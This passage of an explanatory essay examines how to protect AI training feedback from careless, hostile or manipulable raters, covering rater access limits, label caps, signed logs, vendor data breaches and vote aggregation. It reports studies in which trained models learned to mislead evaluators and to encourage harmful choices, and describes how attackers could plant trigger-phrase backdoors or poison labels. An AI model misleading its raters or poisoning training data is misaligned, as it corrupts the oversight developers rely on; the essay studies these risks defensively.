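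A developer can limit the information a model gets about its judge. Williams and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can then use only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who talk with the model are an exception, since what they type reveals something about them.

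Hiding who the judge is from the model may also spread a problem across all users instead of removing it. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites a theoretical result that preference learning optimizes for an average over user types when the type is hidden. A weakness in a minority of raters could therefore slightly change the answers everyone receives.

Blind review, which hides an answer's source from the judge, can remove prejudice about a model, but it doesn't make a misleading argument less misleading. Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and the answers from after training still misled them. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' main studies committed to a first guess before they saw the AI's answer, but that doesn't seem to be enough either.

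A stricter option is to hide the AI's answer from the judge altogether. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average was also 73%, but two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, and they were not part of the randomized comparison. Still, if people do about as well on average without the AI's answer, hiding it is more secure because the model can't steer their mistakes. This works for a question with a short answer, but not when a rater has to compare two replies.

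Feedback based on outcomes has the best evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, which removed the human judge from training. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is close to the experiment that Naboulsi says is missing for fake citations. It suggests that the flawed reward caused at least some of the misleading behavior. Outcome-based feedback works only for judgments that can be checked.

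For other judgments, a developer might wait before asking for feedback. A traveler who approved a false booking confirmation would probably change their mind at the airport. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction relies on a similar idea, but it had not been tested. Delay can also make matters worse. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users were deciding whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage users to try it. The later ratings came from users the chatbot had already influenced, like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories.

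Showing judges arguments for both sides has mixed support. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read both arguments did better when the AI had been wrong, though they did no better on average. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, it matters more for security than the lack of improvement on average, because a hostile or badly trained model does harm when people accept its wrong answers. A 2024 study with weak AI judges found the same benefit, but those judges also did worse when the AI was right.

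In earlier experiments with human judges, debate between two AI systems did better than a single AI adviser. But those experiments had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made trusting it a bad strategy. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than hearing a modern AI system argue for its preferred answer.

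Software that inspects a model's internal activity may not make up for the weaknesses of human judges. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The detector did little better than chance on their own model, which had become misleading by accident.

### Whether training people is enough

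People can learn to resist AI persuasion to some extent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people took an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training and chose the answers that would earn a higher reward, while another 133 watched a video about the history of AI. An AI system then tried to persuade each participant to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or choose a particular hotel. The tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42%, which would lower a 50% persuasion rate to about 37%.

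The result barely reached statistical significance, and the test followed soon after the tutorial, so the effect may fade. Persuasion became less successful for both the charity and the request that resembled fraud, which suggests that part of the effect was general wariness. Wariness alone doesn't help a rater much, because raters have to accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained models misled evaluators who had practiced on warm-up examples and earned more for correct judgments.

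Training raters better also doesn't stop the model from adapting to them. In the example with made-up quotations, suppose a course lowers raters' approval of wrong answers containing such quotations from 70% to 50%. That is still higher than the 40% approval for other wrong answers, so each round of model training multiplies the odds of a made-up quotation by 1.25 instead of 1.75. It now takes 25 rounds instead of ten for 73% of wrong answers to contain one. To stop the increase, raters would have to approve these answers no more often than other wrong ones. They could probably manage that by looking up every quotation, but this would not protect them from a trick that nobody had noticed yet.

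## Limiting what each rater and vendor can see and change

Training will not protect raters from every trick, and it does nothing about raters who are already hostile, so a developer also needs to limit how much harm one rater can do. Least privilege, giving people only the access they need, is hard to apply to raters because their whole job is to submit judgments, which is also their most dangerous power. But the developer can restrict which questions a rater judges, how many, what the rater knows while judging, and who can change the judgment afterward.

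### Who writes the prompts and who sees the answers

An attacker who wants to plant bad behavior behind a trigger phrase needs that phrase in the training data, and the easiest way to get it there is to write the prompt. If the developer supplies every prompt, the attacker has to wait for a suitable one. But supplying every prompt wastes much of what experts know. Katya, a marketer who writes tasks for Mercor, is useful partly because she knows what people in her trade ask.

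A compromise is to let raters write prompts but have a different rater, chosen at random, label the answers. An attacker with 1% of the accounts then writes 1% of the prompts but labels only about 1% of those, so they control both the prompt and the label for about 0.01% of the data. However, the second rater may not understand what the first intended.

Hiding raters' answers from one another stops lazy raters from copying and makes it harder for hostile raters to see how far they can depart from the majority without standing out. But it also prevents a rater who notices that a law has changed from warning the others. A developer can keep most of the benefits and still let raters warn each other by collecting verdicts separately, opening a discussion afterward, and keeping the verdicts from before and after. Reviewers should also not see a rater's name or past scores while they check a value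 judgment, since a bad reputation could make an unusual opinion look like an error. Someone else then has to watch for patterns in each rater's work.

### Capping one person's share

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 labels on one topic, such as vaccines, and caps each rater at 100. An attacker who wants to control 30% of the labels would need 30 colluding accounts supplying 100 each. Without the cap, three accounts supplying 1,000 each would be enough.

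Capping attackers' share of the labels at 30% gives much weaker protection on questions where honest raters disagree. If 90% of honest raters favor answer A and the attackers always choose B, A still gets 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of the labels. The learned score gap falls from 2.20 to 0.53, but the reward model still scores A higher. If only 70% of honest raters favor A, its share drops to 49% and the reward model scores B higher.

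So far, the attackers could spend all their effort on vaccines. Now suppose the topic makes up a tenth of a project with 100,000 labels, each account may do 100 tasks in total, and software assigns the tasks at random. Each account gets about ten vaccine tasks, so the attacker needs about 300 accounts. In general, the number of accounts is

$$N=\frac{sL}{cf}$$

where L is the number of labels on the topic, s is the share the attacker wants, c is the number of tasks each account completes, and f is the fraction of those tasks that fall on the topic. If raters choose their own topics, f can be 1, and a smaller topic takes fewer accounts to attack. With 2,000 labels on the topic, six accounts would control 30%. Under random assignment, f is the topic's share of the whole project, so the attacker needs 30% of the workforce however small the topic is.

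Raters can undo this protection by skipping tasks. An attacker who is free to skip can reject everything except vaccine tasks until they have received 100 of them, which brings the number back to 30. The developer should count skips, though honest raters need to be able to skip tasks they find distressing or do not understand.

These numbers also count accounts rather than people, and one attacker can run many accounts if raters sell them or lend out their passwords. The last column assumes ten accounts per attacker.

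| Rule | Topic labels per account | Accounts needed for 30% | Attackers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, 1,000 labels per account | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Cap of 100, raters choose topics | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Cap of 100, random assignment | about 10 | about 300 | about 30 |
| Cap of 100, random assignment, free skipping | 100 | 30 | 3 |

The attacker also collects the pay for all this work, which covers part of the cost of the accounts.

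The need for expertise is the main obstacle to both random assignment and a cap on labels per rater. Random assignment across a whole workforce sends vaccine questions to people who know nothing about vaccines. If the developer assigns the questions only to 100 qualified people, 30 accounts are again enough to control 30% of the labels. If only 40 people qualify, a cap of 100 labels each would yield only 4,000 labels. To get all 10,000, the developer would need 250 from each person, and 12 accounts would then control 30%.

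### Records that nobody can quietly change

A provenance record shows which account submitted a label, when, under which version of the guideline, and exactly what was on the screen. The rater's device can sign the record by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The code stops matching if anyone alters the record. Each record can also contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting a record breaks the chain. The developer adds corrections as new entries. It also regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outside party, because whoever runs the log could otherwise rebuild the whole chain.

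Good records protect against insiders and software bugs that change labels after collection. Raters are a poor backup, since Wu found that they rarely notice when their choice has been swapped. Good records also let a developer find every label from a dismissed rater and retrain without those labels.

A signature shows which key approved a label, but not whether the rater meant it. If the vendor holds the raters' keys, it can sign any label in their names. The main drawback of signing is that raters lose privacy, because the log permanently records who gave which opinion on religion or abortion. The developer can reduce this risk by logging pseudonyms and keeping the list of real names elsewhere.

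### Checking who is at the keyboard

An identity check at hiring is of little use once the owner has sold the account, so vendors have a reason to repeat it, but repeated checks can provoke objections. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Vienna privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries in October 2026 about Outlier, a Scale AI platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege repeated biometric checks through the company Persona, tracking by advertising tools, and unanswered requests from workers for their own data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, they also allege that trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of the whole work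 session. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says that contributors consent to its practices. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo wrote.

Even a perfect face scan can't stop an account's owner from passing it and then letting someone else use the account, for money or under threat. A less invasive approach would be to repeat the scan only when something changes, such as the device or the bank account that receives the pay, and to keep the result but delete the images. This would miss some sold accounts, but it would leave much less data to steal.

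### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and some were editable. The findings covered thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential manuals on improving Google's chatbot Bard and 700 prompts from an xAI project (summarized in Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*).

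A guideline that anyone with the link can edit is a bigger risk than a hostile rater, because whoever edits it can influence every label. Caps or random assignment would not help, since honest raters would follow the altered instruction. Ticong does not report that anyone tampered with a document.

Being able to read the files was also dangerous. Spreadsheets listed contractors' personal email addresses next to labels such as "low quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other documents recorded pay disputes and the names of people banned by mistake. Someone looking for raters to bribe could use these files to find people with a grievance and contact them. Scale AI had tried to hide its clients' names, but some files still carried Google's branding.

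This was among the easiest failures to prevent. Raters need to read the current guideline, but very few people need to edit it. Scale AI responded by disabling public sharing and opening an investigation. Disabling public links probably slows work somewhat, since new contractors have to wait for an account before they can open a document.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach began in March 2026, when attackers planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free third-party tool that connects programs to AI services. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told affected contractors that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded personal data. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, a figure Mercor did not confirm.

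By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, contractors' facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims". The copy of its notice that Massachusetts published has a blank where the types of data should be, so it can't be used to check the allegations. In a public statement, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud.

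If the allegations are right, monitoring meant to protect the work created new data to steal. Screenshots can catch a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer, but they also copy the client's prompts and guidelines into another database. Stolen interview videos and identity documents might help a thief pass a later check as the contractor, which would weaken the defense they were collected for. The contractor can't change their face as they would a stolen password. Meta had a similar problem when it recorded its own staff's mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reports that Meta paused the program in June 2026 because the program had let the whole company see sensitive data.

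The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Mercor served several rival developers at once, so a single theft could expose all of their labeling methods. After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Mercor may come to serve more rivals, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients.

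For vendors, least privilege means supplying the people while the client keeps the prompts, guidelines and labels on its own systems. Mercor said that many of its customers already work this way, and that this kept the impact on customer information "very limited". This is the company's own account, but the reasoning is sound, because an intruder cannot take data from Mercor that it doesn't store. The client then has to run the labeling software itself, and the vendor can no longer check the work because it cannot see it.

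Losing customers does not seem to be much of a deterrent. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended all its work with Mercor. Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. The security improvements that Mercor listed after the breach include new passwords and access keys, tighter network controls and round-the-clock monitoring, but not collecting less data about contractors.

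### How much a rater should know

Managers told Katya only that she worked for "the client". The security case for this is that a rater who doesn't know whose model they are training cannot easily act on a grudge against that company, sell its plans or boast about the job online. Hiding the client's name also makes bribery harder, because an outsider who wants to influence a particular model has to find out who is training it. Raters who know the client may also let their opinion of the company affect how they judge its model's answers.

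The case for telling raters more is that people cannot judge whether an answer is good without knowing who will read it. Suppose a model can answer a question about drugs frankly or cautiously. If raters know that the reader is an adult, 90% prefer the frank answer, and if they know that the reader is a child, 10% do. If nobody tells them, and half imagine an adult and half a child, the result is

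$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5$$

The reward model learns no preference, just as if someone had flipped half the labels at random. The developer might also conclude that people are deeply divided, although nine in ten would agree in either case. Informed raters can notice when a guideline does not suit its purpose, so they are one of the few checks on its author.

Secrecy is the better default for checkable judgments. A rater can decide whether a program runs or a cited case exists without knowing who is asking or why. For value judgments, raters need to know the audience, the setting and the product's purpose. They rarely need the client's name, and a line such as "adults using a free public chatbot, without supervision" gives most of the context while revealing little. When a task contains both kinds of judgment, the developer can give the checkable parts to raters who see nothing else.

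If a model will help choose military targets or replace the raters' own profession, many raters would want to know, and some would refuse the work. Telling them respects their right to refuse, but the model will then learn only the values of the raters who stay, who will be more comfortable with the purpose than those who left. If the developer keeps the purpose secret, the objectors stay, but their labels don't show what they think of the purpose because they never considered it. For such sensitive purposes, the case for telling raters is stronger, and the developer should record how many refused and, if they will say, why.

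## Using several raters, and when more raters do not help

Access limits reduce the number of bad labels one rater can submit, but they don't correct those labels. To correct them, a developer needs other people to rate the same items. This redundancy works much better against careless raters than against anything that affects many raters at once.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose five raters answer a checkable question separately, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

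$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5=0.058$$

If five raters each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. One hostile rater in the group can undo most of this gain. If that rater always gives the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the other four err, which happens 18% of the time. Assigning raters at random reduces this risk, because an attacker with 1% of the accounts will have a vote in only about 5% of such groups.

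The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But raters read the same guideline, share many beliefs and may secretly use the same chatbot. Suppose each rater is wrong on 20% of questions, and half of those errors come from a common cause. Then everyone is wrong together on 10% of questions, and on the rest each rater errs independently, often enough to bring their total to 20%.

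| Raters per question | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding more raters never brings the last column below 10%. The shared errors are also hard to notice because all the raters agree on them, so a developer who judges quality by agreement would count these wrong labels among its best.

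Real raters can fall well short of the accuracy in the independent column. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked, at Google DeepMind's request, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences were harder to check than others, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the workers shared a false belief. But difficulty has much the same effect, because if most people get a question wrong, adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

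### Separate work, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting one another and a voting mechanism takes the majority's output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on the same million test cases and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

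Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with others.

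Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, screening raters could likewise remove people with odd misunderstandings, so that more of the remaining errors are ones everybody makes. The experiment covered a single small program, so its tenfold excess should not be applied to raters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Raters err far more often than such software, so a developer can count how often they err together on questions with known answers.

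Some systems that Knight and Leveson describe respond to disagreement without taking a vote. On parts of the Swedish railways, two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. For checkable questions, a developer can similarly send disagreements to a specialist instead of using a majority vote, in which three tired raters could outvote two careful ones. This still misses errors that all the raters share.

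### When extra people weaken security

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length.

An added component can fail in a way that destroys all the others. An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying when the rest stop, but it could also catch fire. The closest equivalent for raters is a leak. Assigning five raters to an item protects the label from any one of them, but each of them could also leak the prompt or the guideline.

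Unlike engine parts, people also know when they have backups. Sagan calls the result "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to take up the slack. Suppose a rater who works alone is wrong 20% of the time, but raters who know that four others will see the same item read less carefully and are wrong 35% of the time. The majority of five is then wrong 23.5% of the time, so the developer pays five times as much for a worse label. Not telling raters how many people share an item should reduce shirking.

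Finally, people may take more risks because they trust the backup. Managers at the company that built the space shuttle Challenger's boosters stopped supporting a delay to its 1986 launch after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the cold weakened both seals. A developer with five raters per item might similarly give them less time per item or dismiss the reviewers.

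*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply published alongside Sagan's article, shows that the best number of guards depends heavily on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's shirking example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force does best with two guards and is useless with six. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force does best with five guards and its effectiveness never falls to zero. There were no public data on which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn adds that a larger force has enough people to require that two always be present, and that a single traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. He also warns that hurried hiring weakens background checks, which is a risk for any vendor that has to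 find thousands of raters quickly.

### Finding unreliable raters from agreement alone

A simple majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. It would be better to weight raters by accuracy, and Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate that accuracy without an answer key. Their example used anesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery, made on a four-point scale.

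To see why this is possible, consider yes-or-no questions and raters who err independently. If rater i is right with probability p_i, then raters i and j agree with probability

$$p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 82% of questions, and each agrees with Carl on 58%. Then either Ann and Ben must be right 90% of the time and Carl 60%, or Ann and Ben must be right 10% of the time and Carl 40%. The labels fit both accounts equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar mirror-image ambiguity, on a larger scale, in human goals. In both cases, the developer chooses between the two accounts using a belief that doesn't come from the data. Here, it is the belief that raters usually do better than chance.

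With many raters and more than two possible answers, a computer finds the accuracies in steps:

1. It takes the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. It compares each rater with these guesses and builds a table of that rater's errors, such as how often they call a sick patient healthy.
3. It works out the probability of each possible answer again, giving more weight to raters with better tables.
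4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Once the method has these tables, it can overrule a majority. If two raters who are right 60% of the time say yes and one who is right 95% of the time says no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of no are

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{(0.6/0.4)^2}\approx 8.4$$

This gives the lone rater about an 89% probability of being right. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer gets no weight, because their click is equally likely whatever the truth is. The method also learns to reverse the answers of a rater who is nearly always wrong, which makes those answers useful.

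The Dawid-Skene method is widely available. Toloka, a company that sells data labeling, documents a version in *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*. But the method relies on two assumptions that raters can break. The first is that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If four raters share a false belief and a fifth is right, the method may identify the four as experts and the fifth as unreliable. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) explains the second assumption, that each item belongs to one "true" category.

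One of their examples shows why the second assumption matters. Five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth were decayed. In 789 cases, the fifth dentist saw decay and the other four did not. According to the model, the fifth dentist was better than the others at recognizing decay but worse at recognizing healthy teeth. Examining the teeth directly could show whether that was right. If five people disagree about whether a joke is too cruel, there is nothing further to examine, but the same software will still produce a poor error table for the dissenter.

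### Ten dissenters in a hundred

Suppose 100 raters compare a model's answers to people who have just received a terminal diagnosis. Ninety prefer frank answers and ten prefer gentle ones. The ten may be attackers who want the model to hide bad news, or they may come from a community in which families, not strangers, break such news. If attackers give the same labels that raters from that community would give, no calculation on the labels can tell the two groups apart.

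Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in systems where many machines train one model together. They call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything at all, including messages designed to do the most harm. Early defenses looked for outliers, which works if honest participants have similar data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), proved a limit for cases where honest participants differ:

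$$\text{error}\ \geq\ c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Here δ is the share of participants who may be Byzantine. ζ² measures how much honest participants differ, as the average squared distance between the change each would make to the model and the average of those changes. The error is the squared size of the average change honest participants would still make after training. The constant c does not depend on the training method.

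The diagnosis example shows where the limit comes from. Let each rater choose a level of frankness from 0 to 10. Ninety choose 7 and ten choose 2. If the ten are attackers, the honest average is 7, and if they are honest, it is 6.5. The developer has to pick one number without knowing which is true, so in one of the two cases it will be off by at least 0.25, or 0.0625 when squared. In this example δ is 0.1, and ζ² is 2.25 if all the raters are honest. A little algebra gives the same result:

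$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}=\frac{0.1\times 2.25}{3.6}=0.0625$$

The limit does not depend on the number of raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters dissent, the developer faces the same choice. The limit disappears only if there are no possible attackers or if all honest people agree.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which puts participants into small random groups and averages each group before looking for outliers. This makes an honest minority stand out less, but it does the same for attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of size s can multiply the attackers' share by s in the worst case. If ten attackers among 100 raters land in ten different groups of five, they contaminate half of the 20 groups.

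The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the labels. It can check whether the ten accounts share a device, a payment route or a recruiter. It can also look for what the ten people have in common and recruit others like them through a different channel. If the dissenters speak for a community, the new recruits should often give similar answers, whereas an attacker would have to corrupt the recruits too to get the same result. This takes time, and it works only for groups the developer can identify and reach.

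### Raters who exaggerate

Between the honest minority and the attacker are raters who sincerely want something and misreport their preferences to get more of it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can remove the incentive. They call a method strategyproof if honest answers always serve a rater at least as well as any others, whatever the other raters do. In symbols, for every rater i,

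$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat{\pi}(D_i^*,D_{-i}))\big]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i,D_{-i}))\big]$$

D*_i stands for rater i's honest labels, D̃_i for labels given as if rater i had other preferences, and D_{−i} for everyone else's labels. π̂ is the model trained on the labels, and J_i is how much rater i benefits from that model. 𝔼 is an average over the randomness in the labels.

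The methods they examined fail this test. In one of their examples, which the table puts in terms of writing style, one rater wants detail and another wants warmth. Style A offers half a unit of each, while Style B offers three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The training method estimates each rater's preferences and picks the style with the higher total.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
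| True benefit to the rater who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True benefit to the rater who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater gets style B by pretending to dislike warmth. That rater gains a quarter of a unit, and the other loses half a unit. A preference label doesn't record how strong a preference is, but a rater can still exaggerate by making the same choice every time, because consistent choices produce a large gap in scores under the Bradley-Terry formula.

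In the worst case, a single rater can reduce the group's benefit from near its maximum to almost nothing, however many raters there are. They do this by faking a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about but that happens to accompany the answer they want.

Preventing all such manipulation can make the resulting model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model. With 100 raters, it can guarantee no more than 1% of the achievable benefit. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. If at least three candidates can win, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying is one that always picks the same voter's favorite. That candidate may be everyone else's last choice. The k-fold loss is the worst case, and most groups of raters disagree less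 than they would in that case.

The proposed method achieves better results by tolerating a small incentive for raters to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favorable values within the margins. Using the median discourages exaggeration. If five raters value caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the fourth rater claims 100 instead of 4, the average rises to 22.2 but the median stays at 3.

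The guarantee assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that training can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Features of real answers can rarely be adjusted separately, since more detail usually means more length. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels halve it. More raters make the median more stable, but they also increase part of the possible loss. To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many labels from each.

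Using the median can also hide severe harm to a minority. Suppose 90 raters mildly favor a behavior, scoring it +1, and ten suffer badly from it, scoring it −20. The average is −1.1, so a model meant to maximize average benefit should avoid the behavior, but the median is +1. Kleine Buening and colleagues' convergence result relies on the median being close to the average when there are many raters, which isn't true when opinion is this lopsided.

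### Two systems open to strangers

Tournesol and Community Notes both collect judgments from members of the public whom nobody has interviewed or hired, so their designers had to plan for manipulation from the start.

Tournesol, a nonprofit project, asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos on qualities such as reliability. It gives more voting power to people who have an email address from a trusted institution or whom trusted users vouch for. It combines the volunteers' scores with a modified median that limits how far any one person can move a video's score. These measures protect against fake accounts and exaggeration, but a minority without institutional connections would have little influence.

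Community Notes lets users of the social network X write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. In its basic form, the published algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\mu+h_u+h_n+f_u f_n$$

The average rating is μ, and h_u is how generously the user rates notes in general. The product f_u f_n measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, h_n, is the note's appeal to people of different viewpoints, and X displays the note if h_n is high enough. X may therefore not display a note that a large majority likes if everyone who likes it is on the same side.

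This makes it hard to publish a one-sided note, since an attacker needs accounts that appear to belong to both sides. Blocking a note is easier, because the attacker needs only enough accounts on one side to make the note look partisan. Contributors told the magazine Wired in 2023 that they coordinated their votes. In a 2025 simulation, *Community Notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation*, Truong and colleagues found that a minority of 5% to 20% bad raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happens on X.

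If used for AI training, the two designs would treat our ten dissenters differently. Tournesol's approach would limit their influence whether or not they were honest. An approach like Community Notes could give them real power if they were on one side of the main division among raters, but would largely ignore them if they disagreed about something else. Requiring agreement across viewpoints also suits Community Notes better than a chatbot, because X can show no note when raters don't agree, while a chatbot usually has to give some answer.

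### AI judges as a different kind of rater

If people tend to make the same mistakes, a non-human rater might help more than a sixth or seventh person. Jain and colleagues tested this on their 1,918 sentences with an AI judge that searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

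The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those 280 and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

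When raters saw only quotations, they were right 79.3% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, up from 71.3% without help, and did no worse on those it had judged wrongly. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not help overall. They did much better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but worse on those it had judged wrongly. In a later round, when the raters had become better at the task, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

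People and AI make some of the same errors. On the 280 difficult sentences, unassisted individuals were wrong 28.7% of the time when the AI was right and 38.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. Some sentences are hard for anyone to check, and a false claim that appears on many websites can fool both a person and a search tool. AI judges also have their own weaknesses, such as the tendency to give way under pressure that Wu found. A model trained with both kinds of judge has to satisfy both, which is harder than satisfying either one, but training will still reward any trick that works on both.

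Confident errors are a bigger problem for this design. The AI judge was wrong on about 236 sentences. Only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people decided, so the other 125 or so never reached a person. Fifty runs of one model are also much less independent than 50 people, so they can agree because they share the same mistake. An attacker would therefore try to make the AI judge confidently wrong, so that no person checks its answer. Sending people a random share of the confident cases as well would catch some of these errors. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

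The points above apply to questions of fact. On a value question, an AI judge can only predict what people would say, and it learned to do so largely from earlier human judgments. Counting its verdict as another vote counts those earlier opinions twice. If ten of 100 raters dissent, adding 100 verdicts from a model that always predicts the majority view would shrink the dissent from 10% to 5%, even though no one had changed their mind. An AI judge can still help on such questions by finding relevant facts or pointing out that a rater has overlooked part of an answer, as long as its own verdict isn't counted.

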